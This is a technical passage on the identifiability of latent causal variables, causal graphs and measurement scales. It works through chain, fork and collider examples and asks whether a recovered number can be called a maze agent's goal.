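Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, derive such a pattern from the causal graph of the latent variables. A variable's direct causes in this graph are its parents, and the variables it directly causes are its children. A *surrounding parent* of a variable is a parent that also directly causes all of that variable's children. The data come from several environments that change the strength of the causal links but never remove a link. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that each recovered number then depends on its own variable and, at most, on that variable's surrounding parents. (The graph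 itself is recovered too, apart from the names of its nodes.)

Consider the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃. For a linear version, let

Z₂ = aZ₁ + ε₂ and Z₃ = bZ₂ + ε₃

where a and b differ between environments and the ε terms are independent noise. Z₁ has no parents. Z₂ has the parent Z₁, but Z₁ does not directly cause Z₃, so it isn't a surrounding parent. Z₃ has no children, so its parent Z₂ trivially causes all of them and *is* a surrounding parent. We should therefore recover Z₁ and Z₂ cleanly, and Z₃ mixed with Z₂.

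Z₃ stays mixed because a rival model can use V₃ = Z₃ + Z₂ in its place. Then V₃ = (b + 1)Z₂ + ε₃, which has the same form as the equation for Z₃, with a coefficient larger by one. The rival mixing function subtracts Z₂ from V₃ before producing the observations, so they don't change. This works in every environment, whatever the value of b.

Z₂ cannot be mixed with Z₁ in the same way. Suppose an alternative model replaces Z₂ with V₂ = Z₂ + Z₁. Then Z₃ = b(V₂ − Z₁) + ε₃ depends directly on Z₁, but in a chain the first variable may affect the last only through the middle one. Replacing Z₃ with Z₃ + bZ₁ would cancel the direct dependence, but b changes between environments, and the formula for the last variable must stay the same because all environments share one mixing function. The variation in Z₂'s effect on Z₃ therefore allows Z₂ to be recovered without any mixture of Z₁.

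Jin and Syrgkanis also show that a better method would not remove the remaining mixture. For any model and environments that meet their conditions, there is an equally good rival model in which every variable contains all its surrounding parents. This holds even if each environment makes a soft intervention on only one variable, changing its mechanism without cutting the links from its causes. A hard intervention cuts those links, but a soft one leaves the mixture in place however close it comes to a hard one. If a soft intervention reduces b to 0.001, the rival model has a coefficient of 1.001 and fits equally well.

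A hard intervention on Z₃ does help, because it makes Z₃ independent of Z₂. In the rival model, V₃ = Z₃ + Z₂ still depends on Z₂, so the same experiment cannot be a hard intervention on V₃. This rules out the rival only if the analyst knows that the intervention was hard. Otherwise, the experiment could be a soft intervention on V₃ with a coefficient of 1 on Z₂.

### How general the result is

The original theorem assumes that the causal links and the mixing are linear, and requires at least as many environments as variables. It also assumes that at most one noise term is Gaussian, that no two noise terms have the same distribution, and that each term's distribution stays the same across environments. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) drops the last two assumptions, because measuring devices in different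 laboratories may well have different noise. Its method still recovers the variables only up to mixing with surrounding parents.

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, reach the same ambiguity with nonlinear mixing and Gaussian noise. Their causal links must be nonlinear in at least some environments, and they require many more environments. By their formula the chain requires at least 14, compared with 3 in the linear theorem. (A revised version of their paper withdraws an earlier claim that the result was stronger than that of Jin and Syrgkanis.)

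The table shows which variables in the chain remain mixed under each kind of data. The rows on single interventions follow results that Chen and colleagues summarize, and the row on conditional independence applies an earlier theorem that Ng and colleagues build on.

| Data and assumptions | Number for Z₁ may contain | Number for Z₂ may contain | Number for Z₃ may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft intervention per variable, linear mixing | Z₁ | Z₁, Z₂ | Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ |
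| Varied environments, using only conditional independence | Z₁, Z₂ | Z₂ | Z₂, Z₃ |
| Varied environments, with one of the causal models above | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₂, Z₃ |
| One hard intervention per variable, linear mixing | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ |

Which variables are mixed depends on the graph. If Z₂ is the only effect of both Z₁ and Z₃, the recovered Z₂ may be a mixture of all three variables, while the other two are unmixed. If we add a direct link from Z₁ to Z₃ to our chain, Z₁ becomes a surrounding parent of both other variables, and only Z₁ stays unmixed.

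Simulations agree with the theory. Jin and Syrgkanis generated random linear models with 5, 8 or 10 variables, and their algorithm found the right graph for about 80 percent of them. The median error was below 1 percent when they counted only departures from the permitted mixtures. For variables with surrounding parents, the error relative to the true variable was usually much larger. Ng and colleagues simulated the chain with nonlinear mixing. The recovered Z₁ and Z₂ each followed the true variable closely, but the recovered Z₃ followed Z₃ less closely, as expected if it also contains Z₂.

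### A goal variable at the end of the chain

This matters for goals because a goal variable may well be the last in its chain. Suppose closeness to the coin affects the agent's estimate of its chance of reaching the coin, and this estimate affects how much weight the coin has as a goal. The goal weight has no latent children, because the agent's moves are part of the recordings. The value recovered for the goal weight could then be the goal weight plus the estimated chance.

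In arbitrary units, the recovered number is 4 both when the estimate is 3 and the goal weight is 1, and when the estimate is 1 and the goal weight is 3. An alarm based on this number would also go off when the coin had only become easier to reach. We therefore can't call the number the goal weight, even though the theorem separates it from closeness to the coin.

The mixture is harmless for some uses. Because the number for the estimate is clean, we can pick out recordings with the same estimate. Among these, the contaminated number depends only on the goal weight, and either always rises with it or always falls as it rises. Shifts work as they did for c + e. Adding 1 to the contaminated number changes only the goal weight, but adding 1 to the clean number changes the estimate and also lowers the goal weight.

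Adding another latent variable can also remove the contamination. Suppose the goal weight affects a planned route, and the estimate affects the route only through the goal weight. The estimate is then no longer a surrounding parent of the goal weight, so we can recover the goal weight cleanly if its effect on the route varies enough between environments. The route is contaminated instead. If the estimate also affects the route directly, the goal weight is contaminated again, so whether we may name the goal weight can depend on a link between two other variables.

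### Naming the block or its members

We can name a block as a whole if we know what its variables have in common. In the maze with the altered clock, we can give the two recovered numbers a joint name such as "closeness to coin and exit", because we know that the paired observations preserve these two things and nothing else. The example of the crops shows that we need to check what the pairs actually preserve.

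The block's name does not apply to the individual numbers inside it. In our table of equivalence classes, the block version of coin and exit was (c + e, e + (c + e)²), which is (7, 54) in the running state. If we call these numbers u and v, then c = u + u² − v, which gives 7 + 49 − 54 = 2. A flexible predictor could learn this formula with enough labelled recordings, but a linear probe could not represent it.

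Changing only one number in the block can give a badly wrong result. Another recording has a closeness of 3 to the coin and 1 to the exit, and its block is (4, 17). If we copy both numbers into the running state, we get (3, 1, 1) in every equally good model. If we copy only the 4, we get the block (4, 54), which corresponds to a closeness of −34 to the coin and 38 to the exit. A laboratory whose block was (c, e) would have got 3 and 5 by copying only the first number.

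A coarse variable is sometimes what we want. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say they mainly want to separate content from style, rather than find individual factors, so that the content can be used for other tasks. If we want to know whether the agent's moves depend on its position or only on the clock, the block for coin and exit is the right variable, and splitting it would add nothing. If the coin lies at the exit in every level the agent will ever play, "closeness to the square with the coin and the exit" is also a good variable.

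I think this reply is right, but only if the question is equally coarse. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the exit behave identically while the coin and the exit are in the same place. Asking which one an agent would follow if they were moved apart is asking about a difference inside the block. Calling the block "the coin variable" would assume, without evidence, that the agent would follow the coin.

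## Causal graphs recovered up to relabelling or Markov equivalence

Even when each recovered coordinate follows a single variable, we don't know which variable it is. A causal graph might help us identify it. For example, we might call a variable the goal if it drives the agent's plans. But a recovered graph can leave open which node stands for which variable and which way some of the arrows point.

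This example has three latent variables: X is the agent's closeness to the coin, Z is how directly its planned route leads to the coin, and Y is what we suspect is the weight of the coin as a goal. To treat the two ambiguities separately, we first assume we can observe all three variables, so that only the arrows are unknown.

### Arrows that observation cannot orient

Without experiments, the main evidence about the arrows in a causal graph is conditional independence. If X affects Z only through Y, then X and Z are correlated overall but independent among recordings with the same Y. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. Directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) are graphs of arrows without loops. Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same colliders, as Ni (2026) recounts in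 *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction. A collider is a variable that receives arrows from two others that are not adjacent to each other.

If Y is adjacent to both X and Z, and X and Z are not adjacent, there are four possible graphs.

| Graph | X and Z overall | X and Z among recordings with the same Y |
|---|---|---|
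| X → Y → Z (chain) | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y ← Z (reverse chain) | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y → Z (fork) | dependent | independent |
| X → Y ← Z (collider) | independent | dependent |

The chain, the reverse chain and the fork are Markov equivalent, but the collider is not equivalent to any of them. Holding Y fixed makes the collider's two causes, X and Z, dependent because, if both raise Y, a recording with a low X must have a higher Z to reach the same Y.

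Suppose the relations are linear and each variable has mean zero and variance one. The correlation is 0.8 between X and Y and 0.5 between Y and Z. The three equivalent graphs imply a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 between X and Z, while the collider implies zero. If we observe 0.4, we can rule out the collider, but no number of recordings will let us choose among the other three.

Each of the three graphs is also plausible. In the chain, being near the coin makes the agent value it more and so plan a more direct route. In the fork, valuing the coin makes the agent both stay near it and plan a direct route to it. In the reverse chain, Y could be the agent's speed towards the coin rather than a goal. The plan determines this speed, which brings the agent closer to the coin.

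Analysts summarize a Markov equivalence class with a graph that has an arrowhead only where all members of the class agree. For the class containing X → Y → Z, this graph is X – Y – Z. Inferring it from independences requires faithfulness, meaning that no independence arises because effects happen to cancel.

Stronger assumptions can determine the direction of more arrows, and Ni describes two that would settle our example. One is that the relations are linear with independent, non-Gaussian noise. Regressing an effect on its cause then leaves a residual that is independent of the cause, but regressing the cause on the effect leaves one that is only uncorrelated with the effect. The other is that all the noise terms have the same variance, in which case the variable with the smallest variance comes first in the causal order.

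Both clues depend on the scale of the variables. We erased the second by standardizing, which Ni warns is not harmless for methods of this kind. Elementwise recovery has the same problem, because the true variances are unknown and a coordinate that returns the cube of Y has no linear relation to X. Conditional independence is still preserved, as independence was in the example of speed and collisions, so an analyst with elementwise recovery can still find the Markov equivalence class.

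### Naming a node by its position

Suppose two laboratories have each recovered a graph with nodes numbered 1 to 3, without knowing the nodes' names, and want to know whether their nodes correspond. A graph isomorphism is a renaming of one graph's nodes that makes all its links and arrows match the other's. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a graph to itself. We can identify a node by its position only if every symmetry leaves it in place.

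The path X – Y – Z has two symmetries, one that leaves every node in place and one that swaps X and Z. Neither moves Y, so "the node linked to both others" refers to the same variable in both laboratories. No such description distinguishes X from Z. Locating Y also does not determine whether Y acts on Z, because the edge between them points toward Z in some graphs in the class and toward Y in others.

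Knowing the arrows can help us tell which node is which. The chain X → Y → Z has no symmetry except the identity, so we can identify each node by its position (first, middle or last). In the fork X ← Y → Z and the collider X → Y ← Z, we can still swap X and Z even though we know both arrows. If there are no arrows, any reordering is a symmetry, so the order of the nodes is as ambiguous as in nonlinear ICA.

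The laboratories can often still match the ends using information outside the graph. One end has a correlation of 0.8 with the middle node and the other has 0.5, so the laboratories can agree on which end is which, but they still don't know which end is closeness to the coin. Even the middle node, whose position is unique, can be identified as the goal weight only if we already know that the goal weight belongs in the middle.

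### Listing the effects that remain possible

Suppose again that the variables are observed and have known names. The class does not determine how much Z would change if we raised Y by one standard deviation, so finding that change is not an identifiable task. However, only a few answers are consistent with the class, and we can list them.

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009) developed a method for this in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*. They wanted to know which genes affect how much vitamin B₂ a bacterium produces, but had only measurements of unmodified gene activity. Their method, known as IDA (intervention calculus when the DAG is absent), assumes jointly Gaussian variables and faithfulness. In its basic form it has four steps:

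1. List every DAG in the equivalence class.
2. In each one, find the parents of the variable whose effect we want.
3. If the response is one of those parents, the effect is zero. Otherwise, regress the response on the variable and its parents, and take the variable's coefficient.
4. Collect the results from all the graphs.

In the chain, Y's parent is X, and regressing Z on Y and X gives Y a coefficient of 0.5. In the fork, Y has no parents, and regressing Z on Y alone also gives 0.5. In the reverse chain, Z is a parent of Y, so the effect of Y on Z is zero. The same procedure gives the other effects in the table.

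| Graph | Effect of Y on Z | Effect of Y on X | Effect of X on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The smallest absolute value in a column is a lower bound on the size of that effect. Here every column contains a zero, so the bound is zero and we can't conclude that any of the effects exists. We do know that the effect of Y on Z is either 0.5 or zero, which rules out a weak effect and a negative one.

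Y might have no effect on Z, or it might have no effect on X, but it affects at least one of them in every graph in the class. Separate lists of the possible values of each effect would not show this.

Listing all the graphs quickly becomes infeasible beyond about ten variables, so Maathuis and colleagues also give a local version that considers only the possible sets of parents of the cause. It tries each subset of the cause's undirected neighbours as additional parents and discards those that would create a new collider there. They prove that this gives the same distinct values as the full list, but it doesn't preserve how often each occurs. For the effect of X on Z, the full list is 0.4, 0 and 0, while the local one is 0.4 and 0. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (2022) gives a larger example in which one value holds in 6 of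 10 graphs, which the local version doesn't show.

Even the full counts can be read as probabilities only if we have some reason to consider the graphs equally likely. For example, Y affects Z in two of our three graphs, but that alone doesn't make the effect two-thirds likely.

With finite data, the local version can also list too many values. In an example from *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020), the possible effects are 3, 2, 1.8 and 0, but the local version returned five estimates (2.9, 2.1, 2.2, 1.9 and 0) because two regressions estimated the same effect. The 0.5 in our example also comes from two regressions, so a real sample might give 0.48 and 0.53 and appear to leave three possibilities instead of two.

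The local shortcut can fail when we intervene on several variables at once. X may have no parents, and so may Z, but if neither had any, the graph would be the collider, which the data have ruled out. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) notes that combining choices that are valid locally generally produces too many sets of parents, and hence too many possible effects.

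### How an experiment shrinks the class

A perfect intervention, which we called a hard intervention in the last section, can be as simple as setting a variable to a random value. The variable then loses its correlation with its former causes but stays correlated with the variables it affects.

| We randomize | X → Y → Z | X ← Y → Z | X ← Y ← Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X still correlated with Y | X no longer correlated with Y | X no longer correlated with Y |
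| Y | Y still correlated with Z only | Y still correlated with both | Y still correlated with X only |
| Z | Z no longer correlated with Y | Z no longer correlated with Y | Z still correlated with Y |

Two graphs are interventionally equivalent, for a given set of experiments, if neither observational data nor those experiments can distinguish them. Randomizing Y distinguishes the chain X → Y → Z, the fork X ← Y → Z, and the reverse chain X ← Y ← Z. Randomizing X identifies the chain if it is the true graph, but otherwise can't separate the fork from the reverse chain, which differ on whether Y affects Z. Randomizing Z either identifies the reverse chain or leaves the chain and the fork, and Y affects Z in both of those. It therefore always shows whether Y affects Z, even though it may not determine the whole graph. So the best experiment depends on which effect we want to know about, and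 it doesn't have to manipulate the suspected cause.

### When the variables themselves are hidden

In reality we don't observe X, Y and Z. We have to recover them and the arrows together, which is harder than doing one after the other. In the chain, Y is 0.8X plus noise and Z is 0.5Y plus noise. A rival model can use the latent variables

X, Y − 0.8X and Z − 0.5Y

which are just X and the two noise terms. They are independent, so the rival's graph has no arrows at all. Its mixing function first rebuilds Y and Z from these numbers and then produces the same recordings. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, call this a "spurious ICA solution". The general case is even worse, because without further restrictions a single data set doesn't determine the independent noise terms either.

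We can't take recovery up to Markov equivalence for granted when there are latent variables. Unless the analyst restricts the model, a single data set may not establish even that two variables are adjacent.

*Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) shows that, assuming the latent variables are discrete, counting the components of a mixture can reveal the hidden structure. Suppose one recorded signal depends only on whether the agent is near the coin. Its distribution is a mixture of two components, one for "near" and one for "far". A second signal depends on whether the agent is near the coin and whether it is near the exit, so its distribution has four components. The joint distribution of the two signals also has four, because both depend on the same coin variable. If they shared no latent variable, it would have eight.

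Their theorem recovers the links from latent to observed variables, along with the joint distribution of the latent variables. It has the following conditions:

- Arrows may run between latent variables and from latent to observed variables, but not between observed variables or from observed to latent ones.
- The variables that one latent variable affects directly in the recordings are never a subset of those that another affects.
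- The model splits the latent variables as finely as it can without giving two of them the same set of observed effects. Otherwise we could merge "near the coin" and "near the exit" into a single variable with four values.
- Every combination of latent values has a positive probability, and different values of the latent causes of any set of observations give those observations different distributions.
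- The data determine the components of the mixture and their weights, as they do for mixtures of Gaussians.

We get the arrows between latent variables by applying ordinary causal discovery to the distribution that the theorem lets us recover. If we rely on faithfulness alone, we get them only up to Markov equivalence. With yes-or-no versions of X, Y and Z, Kivva and colleagues could therefore tell us that Y lies between the other two, but not whether it acts on the plan.

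The discrete model of Zhang and colleagues has the same limit. They describe the latent graph as identifiable up to a relabelling of the latent variables, but their formal definition also treats Markov-equivalent graphs as the same. Their theorem specifies more closely how the latent variables affect the recordings, rather than requiring that the data determine the components of an arbitrary mixture. Besides the conditions on subsets and on the direction of each response from the first section, it requires a faithful latent graph and a positive probability for every latent state. Each latent variable must also affect at least three recorded quantities, arranged so that three binary latent variables need at least seven recorded quantities. The estimation method then draws artificial samples from the fitted latent distribution and searches for a graph that fits them. It is guaranteed to find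 the right equivalence class, but not the right graph within that class.

### Latent graphs from data before and after an intervention

Interventions can orient the remaining arrows, even if nobody records which variable they changed. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) consider the kind of before-and-after pairs from the last section, where all the noise stays the same except the noise for the variable we intervene on. For the maze agent, this would be like replaying a moment with the same random events after resetting one latent variable.

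In such a pair, anything that changes must be the target or one of its effects. If an intervention on Y changes Z but not X, we have the chain. If it changes both X and Z, we have the fork, and if it changes only X, we have the reverse chain. This test is hard to apply because we see only the recordings before and after the intervention, not the latent variables.

Theorem 1 of Brehmer and colleagues recovers the variables elementwise and the full graph up to isomorphism. The two models being compared must have the same number of real-valued latent variables, a faithful graph without cycles, and a smooth, invertible mixing function. Given a variable's parents, its value must be a smooth, invertible function of its noise. Every intervention must be perfect, target at most one variable and draw the new value at random. Each variable must have some chance of being the target.

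In rough outline, the proof starts from the fact that interventions on different variables produce pairs that lie on different surfaces, so a rival model must match each of its targets to one of ours. After a perfect intervention on Z, the new value of Z is independent of the earlier state. A rival coordinate such as Z + Y would still contain the old value of Y and so depend on the earlier state, which contradicts the assumption that the rival's intervention is also perfect. Only functions of a single variable avoid this contradiction. Once we have those coordinates, the effects of the interventions determine the arrows.

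Brehmer and colleagues illustrate what the theorem leaves open with a row of stones that can knock each other over. One model records whether the i-th stone from the front is standing, and an equivalent one records whether the i-th stone from the back has fallen. The numbering and the meaning of each value differ, but the causal relations between the stones are the same. In practice, models that learned an explicit graph together with the variables could get stuck on the wrong graph during training, so Brehmer and colleagues developed a second type of model that represents the graph only implicitly.

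### Latent graphs from separate experiments

Pairs with identical noise are rare outside simulations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead use separate data sets whose individual recordings don't correspond. The data sets share one mixing function and, apart from the interventions, one causal model. For two latent variables, their result requires data without interventions and one perfect intervention on each variable. If the two variables were observed, a single intervention would settle the direction of the arrow. The ratio between the intervened and original distributions must change with the variable everywhere. A further condition excludes coincidences in which a rival model could attribute each intervention to the wrong variable and still fit.

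For any known number of variables, Theorem 4.3 requires two different perfect interventions on each one, so our example needs six data sets. We must know which two data sets come from interventions on the same variable, but we don't need to know which variable it was. The theorem also assumes faithfulness, a smooth and invertible mixing function, and smooth densities that are positive everywhere. The ratio of the two intervened densities must always rise or always fall with the variable, as it does for two Gaussians that differ only in their means. The theorem does not require data collected without interventions.

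Pairs help because the ratio of a recording's probability densities in the two data sets with interventions on Y depends only on Y. The term for how the mixing function stretches space cancels, as in the iVAE proof, and so do the unchanged mechanisms of X and Z. In a rival model, the same ratio must depend on only one recovered coordinate. Both ratios always rise or always fall as their variable increases, so the recovered coordinate is an invertible function of Y. The same argument applies to each pair of data sets, and the arrows then follow from which dependences remain after the interventions.

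The interventions have to be perfect. If they replaced only the noise terms and left the effects of the parents in place, the model without arrows would fit every data set as well as the true one. With such imperfect interventions, some variables can remain mixed with their surrounding parents even if all relations are linear, as in the theorem of Jin and Syrgkanis.

Adding more experiments with unknown targets would not reveal the variables' labels. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that for any intervention in one model, every equivalent model has an intervention that changes the same number of variables and produces the same observations.

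The unknown scales hide the size of an intervention's effect, but we can still recover the *strength* of an arrow. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measure it by how much the joint distribution would change, in KL divergence, if we cut the arrow and fed its target random values of the cause. If our standardized variables are Gaussian, the link between X and Y has a strength of about 0.51 and the link between Y and Z about 0.14 (in natural-log units). Cubing a variable or renumbering the nodes does not change these values. In this example they are also the same in all three Markov-equivalent graphs, because no variable has more than one parent. So we can compare the strengths of two links without knowing their directions, but we can't conclude from a strong link between Y and the plan that Y shapes the plan.

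### Is the variable upstream of the action a goal?

If we know the graph only up to Markov equivalence, we don't know that Y is upstream of the plan, so we can't call it a goal on that basis. In one of the three graphs, the plan determines Y.

In all the latent-variable models above, arrows run from latent variables to recordings and never back. So if the analyst looks at the agent's recorded moves instead of its plan, and those moves are part of the recordings, the analyst has still assumed the direction of any arrow between a latent variable and a move. The data can show which latent variables are linked to the moves, if the theorem recovers those links, but they can't confirm that the influence runs from the variable to the move.

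Suppose perfect interventions have established the chain X → Y → Z, so that Y affects the plan. X also affects the plan, through Y, even though X is only the agent's distance from the coin on a reversed scale. In any agent that responds to its surroundings, perceptions and beliefs affect actions, as goals do, so a variable's effect on the plan doesn't show that it is a goal. Defining a goal as anything that redirects the agent when it changes would make the coin's position one of the agent's goals.

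A belief and a goal can occupy the same position in a causal graph. Suppose the agent's estimate of its chance of reaching the coin and the weight of the coin as a goal both act on the planned route, and neither acts on the other. This graph is a collider, which von Kügelgen and colleagues use as an example of two nodes that we cannot tell apart. Swapping the belief and the goal leaves every arrow in place. The two may differ in strength, which would let laboratories label them consistently but would not show that the stronger one is the goal.

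A node's position can justify calling it the goal if we already know the labelled graph and no other variable shares the goal's position in it. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) studies a similar setting, in which the analyst knows both the causal graph and the variables that each intervention targets. The analyst can then identify a node from the records of the experiment. For the maze agent, we would need similar records of an intervention that we had independent reason to believe directly changed only the goal. Without them, we may call Y a cause of the plan once an experiment has oriented the arrow, but we may not call it a goal.

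## What a goal variable means when only its order is known

Suppose we have evidence, which the causal graph could not supply, that one recovered number, v, tracks how well a state meets the agent's goal, and that higher means better. Elementwise recovery still determines v only up to an increasing function, so the square root or the cube of v would fit the recordings equally well.

Knowing the order is enough to rank sure outcomes. If v is higher for reaching the exit than for reaching the coin, so is every increasing function of v, and both laboratories predict the same choice whenever the agent knows what each option leads to. But people usually want to average a goal variable over uncertain outcomes, add it up over time or weigh it against another goal, and two perfect models can then lead to opposite actions.

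### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes separate the problem of whether numbers can represent a set of observations from the problem of how unique those numbers are. The second determines the scale type, which is in effect the equivalence class of a single variable. A head count has an absolute scale because nothing about it is arbitrary. Age has a ratio scale because we can count it in years or months, but birth is always zero. Temperature has an interval scale because both its unit and its zero are arbitrary.

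An ordinal scale allows every increasing function. An interval scale allows only positive affine maps:

v → αv + β, with α > 0

These maps preserve ratios of differences. If the afternoon is 10 degrees Celsius warmer than the morning, and the morning is 5 degrees warmer than the night, the first gap is twice the second in Fahrenheit too.

Fixing the numbers of two outcomes fixes an interval scale completely, but on an ordinal scale we can still stretch the range between any two fixed points. Narens and Luce (1986) define scale types by the symmetries of whatever is being measured. They found that when we measure onto the real numbers, the only types rich in symmetries without being too redundant are ratio, interval and one between those two, so none lies between ordinal and interval.

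### Three reversals

Let v be 0 if the agent reaches neither the coin nor the exit, 0.4 if it reaches the coin and 1 if it reaches the exit. A gamble with equal chances of reaching the exit or reaching neither has an expected value of 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 from reaching the coin for certain. Taking square roots preserves the order of the three values but changes them to 0, 0.63 and 1. The gamble's expected value is still 0.5, but this is now lower than the coin's 0.63.

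An increasing function can move the middle value anywhere between 0 and 1. The order alone therefore never settles whether a sure coin beats a gamble between the other two outcomes, whatever the odds. Some gambles remain comparable, as we can see by writing the expected value as

v(neither) + P(coin or better) · [v(coin) − v(neither)] + P(exit) · [v(exit) − v(coin)]

Both brackets are positive on every scale, so a gamble with a higher chance of at least the coin and a higher chance of the exit is better on every scale.

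Rankings by total reward over time can reverse in the same way. If one path gives rewards of 1, 1 and 1 in three steps and another gives 2, 0 and 0, the first has the higher total, 3 against 2. Cubing every reward preserves the order of the rewards but changes the totals to 3 and 8, so the second path now ranks higher. Discounting each later step by a further 10 percent lowers the first path's total to 2.71, but the ranking still reverses.

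With two goals, changing the scale of just one can reverse which state is better overall. Suppose closeness measures how well each goal is met. In our running state, the agent's closeness is 2 to the coin and 5 to the exit, while in another state the values are 4 and 2. The sums are 7 and 6, so the running state is better. Squaring only the coin values preserves their order, but the sums become 9 and 18, so the other state is better. The order of each goal's values is enough to compare two states only when one state is at least as good for both goals.

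An interval scale prevents the first reversal, because an affine map changes every expected value in the same way. It also preserves the ranking of sums over time if the paths have the same number of steps. If the numbers of steps differ, the ranking can depend on where zero is set. When each step has a reward of −1, a path of three steps (−3) beats a path of five (−5), but adding 2 to every reward changes the totals to 3 and 5 and reverses the choice. Adding two goals together also requires a common unit. Doubling the coin values in the last example is a positive affine map, and it changes the sums to 9 and 10.

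| Use of the goal variable | Scale that is enough |
|---|---|
| Choosing among sure outcomes | ordinal |
| Choosing among gambles | interval |
| Adding over equal numbers of steps | interval |
| Adding over different numbers of steps | ratio |
| Adding two goals | interval for each, with a common unit |

### Evidence from gambles

Someone who has seen only the agent's choices among sure outcomes can't tell whether it maximizes v or the square root of v. Choices among gambles can distinguish the two. We can offer the agent either a sure coin or a gamble that reaches the exit with some probability and otherwise gives nothing, then vary the probability until the agent is indifferent. An agent that maximizes the expected value of v is indifferent at 40 percent, and one that maximizes the expected square root of v is indifferent at 63 percent.

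John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, which is unique up to a positive affine map. Roughly, the axioms require that the agent can compare any two gambles, that its preferences never run in a circle, that a small enough chance of a different outcome never overturns a strict preference, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred.

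The uniqueness is easy to check for our three outcomes. Let another utility function w also describe the choices, with w(neither) = β and w(exit) = α + β. Indifference at 40 percent requires

w(coin) = 0.4(α + β) + 0.6β = 0.4α + β

which is 0.4 on the old scale after the same affine map. More outcomes would each need an indifference point of their own.

We also have to know what chances the agent believes it faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes a version of expected utility theory with objective probabilities from one with subjective probabilities. Suppose the maze agent's utility for the coin is 0.63, but it mistakes a 40 percent chance of reaching the exit for a 63 percent chance. It will then be indifferent between the coin and a true 40 percent chance of reaching the exit. If we assume it knows the true chance, we will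 wrongly infer that its utility for the coin is 0.40.

Even without that problem, the scale we get from gambles may not be the one we want for other uses. Quiggin (2002) recalls in *Expected utility* that Savage warned against confusing this utility with utility in riskless situations, and that Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Suppose a sure coin meets the agent's goal to a degree of 0.4, but the agent dislikes risk and is indifferent between the coin and the gamble when the chance of winning is 63 percent. A utility of 0.63 correctly predicts which gambles the agent takes. But that doesn't mean the coin gets the agent 63 percent of the way to its goal, or that we may add such numbers over time.

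### Evidence from trade-offs

Additive conjoint measurement can produce an interval scale without gambles. Debreu introduced it in 1960 and Luce and Tukey in 1964, as *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* recounts. It uses only an agent's ranking of combinations of two attributes. The aim is to find functions f and g such that the agent always prefers the combination with the higher f + g.

Suppose a laboratory's coin number is the cube of the true closeness, so that it reads 1, 8 and 27 where the truth is 1, 2 and 3. The exit is either far or near. The agent turns out to be indifferent within each of these pairs:

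- coin number 8 with the exit far, and coin number 1 with the exit near;
- coin number 27 with the exit far, and coin number 8 with the exit near.

Writing each indifference as an equation between sums and rearranging gives

f(8) − f(1) = g(near) − g(far) = f(27) − f(8)

The agent values the steps from 1 to 8 and from 8 to 27 each as much as moving the exit from far to near, so f spaces the three coin numbers equally and undoes the cube. We can extend this to further levels, and measure the exit against a fixed step in the coin. The resulting f and g are unique up to αf + β₁ and αg + β₂, where the shared multiplier α gives both attributes the common unit we lacked when we added two goals.

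We can also treat each step of a path as an attribute. If the agent's choices among paths fit a sum of per-step rewards, we can infer the spacing of those rewards from its willingness to accept less now for more later.

The method needs exact indifferences or many levels. Suppose there are three coin levels with values 0, m and 1, and the exit adds nothing when far and h when near. Suppose the agent strictly ranks all six combinations, and the ranking implies only that m < h < 1 < m + h. For any m between 0 and 1, we can choose an h that satisfies this, so even a complete ranking doesn't narrow down the middle value. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when finite sets of levels fix the scale.

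The agent's preferences must also be representable as a sum, f + g. They aren't if the agent wants the coin only when the exit is near. Even when they are, the equal spacing depends on our choice to add f and g. The product of exp(f) and exp(g) ranks every combination the same way, but equal steps in f or g become unequal steps in exp(f) or exp(g).

Gambles and trade-offs can therefore give different scales for the same agent, both correct. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of f + g makes trade-offs among sure outcomes as if it maximized f + g, because the square root preserves their order. But if f + g is 0, 0.4 and 1 for our three outcomes, the agent prefers the sure coin to the even gamble, although the gamble has the higher expected f + g. Anyone who uses a goal variable should know whether its scale came from gambles or trade-offs.

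### Four ways to change a reward function

Reward learning raises the same questions for agents that act over many steps. Skalse and colleagues define the reward R(s, a, s′) as a function of the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards along its path, with the reward after t steps multiplied by γᵗ for a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Their catalogue consists mostly of four kinds of change to R.

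- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero in states where the episode ends.
- Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for the different places an action may lead to, but preserves their average. It is what made rewards of 1 and 1 look the same as 0 and 2 in our earlier example.
- A zero-preserving monotone map preserves the order of all the rewards and keeps zero at zero. Cubing is one.
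- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

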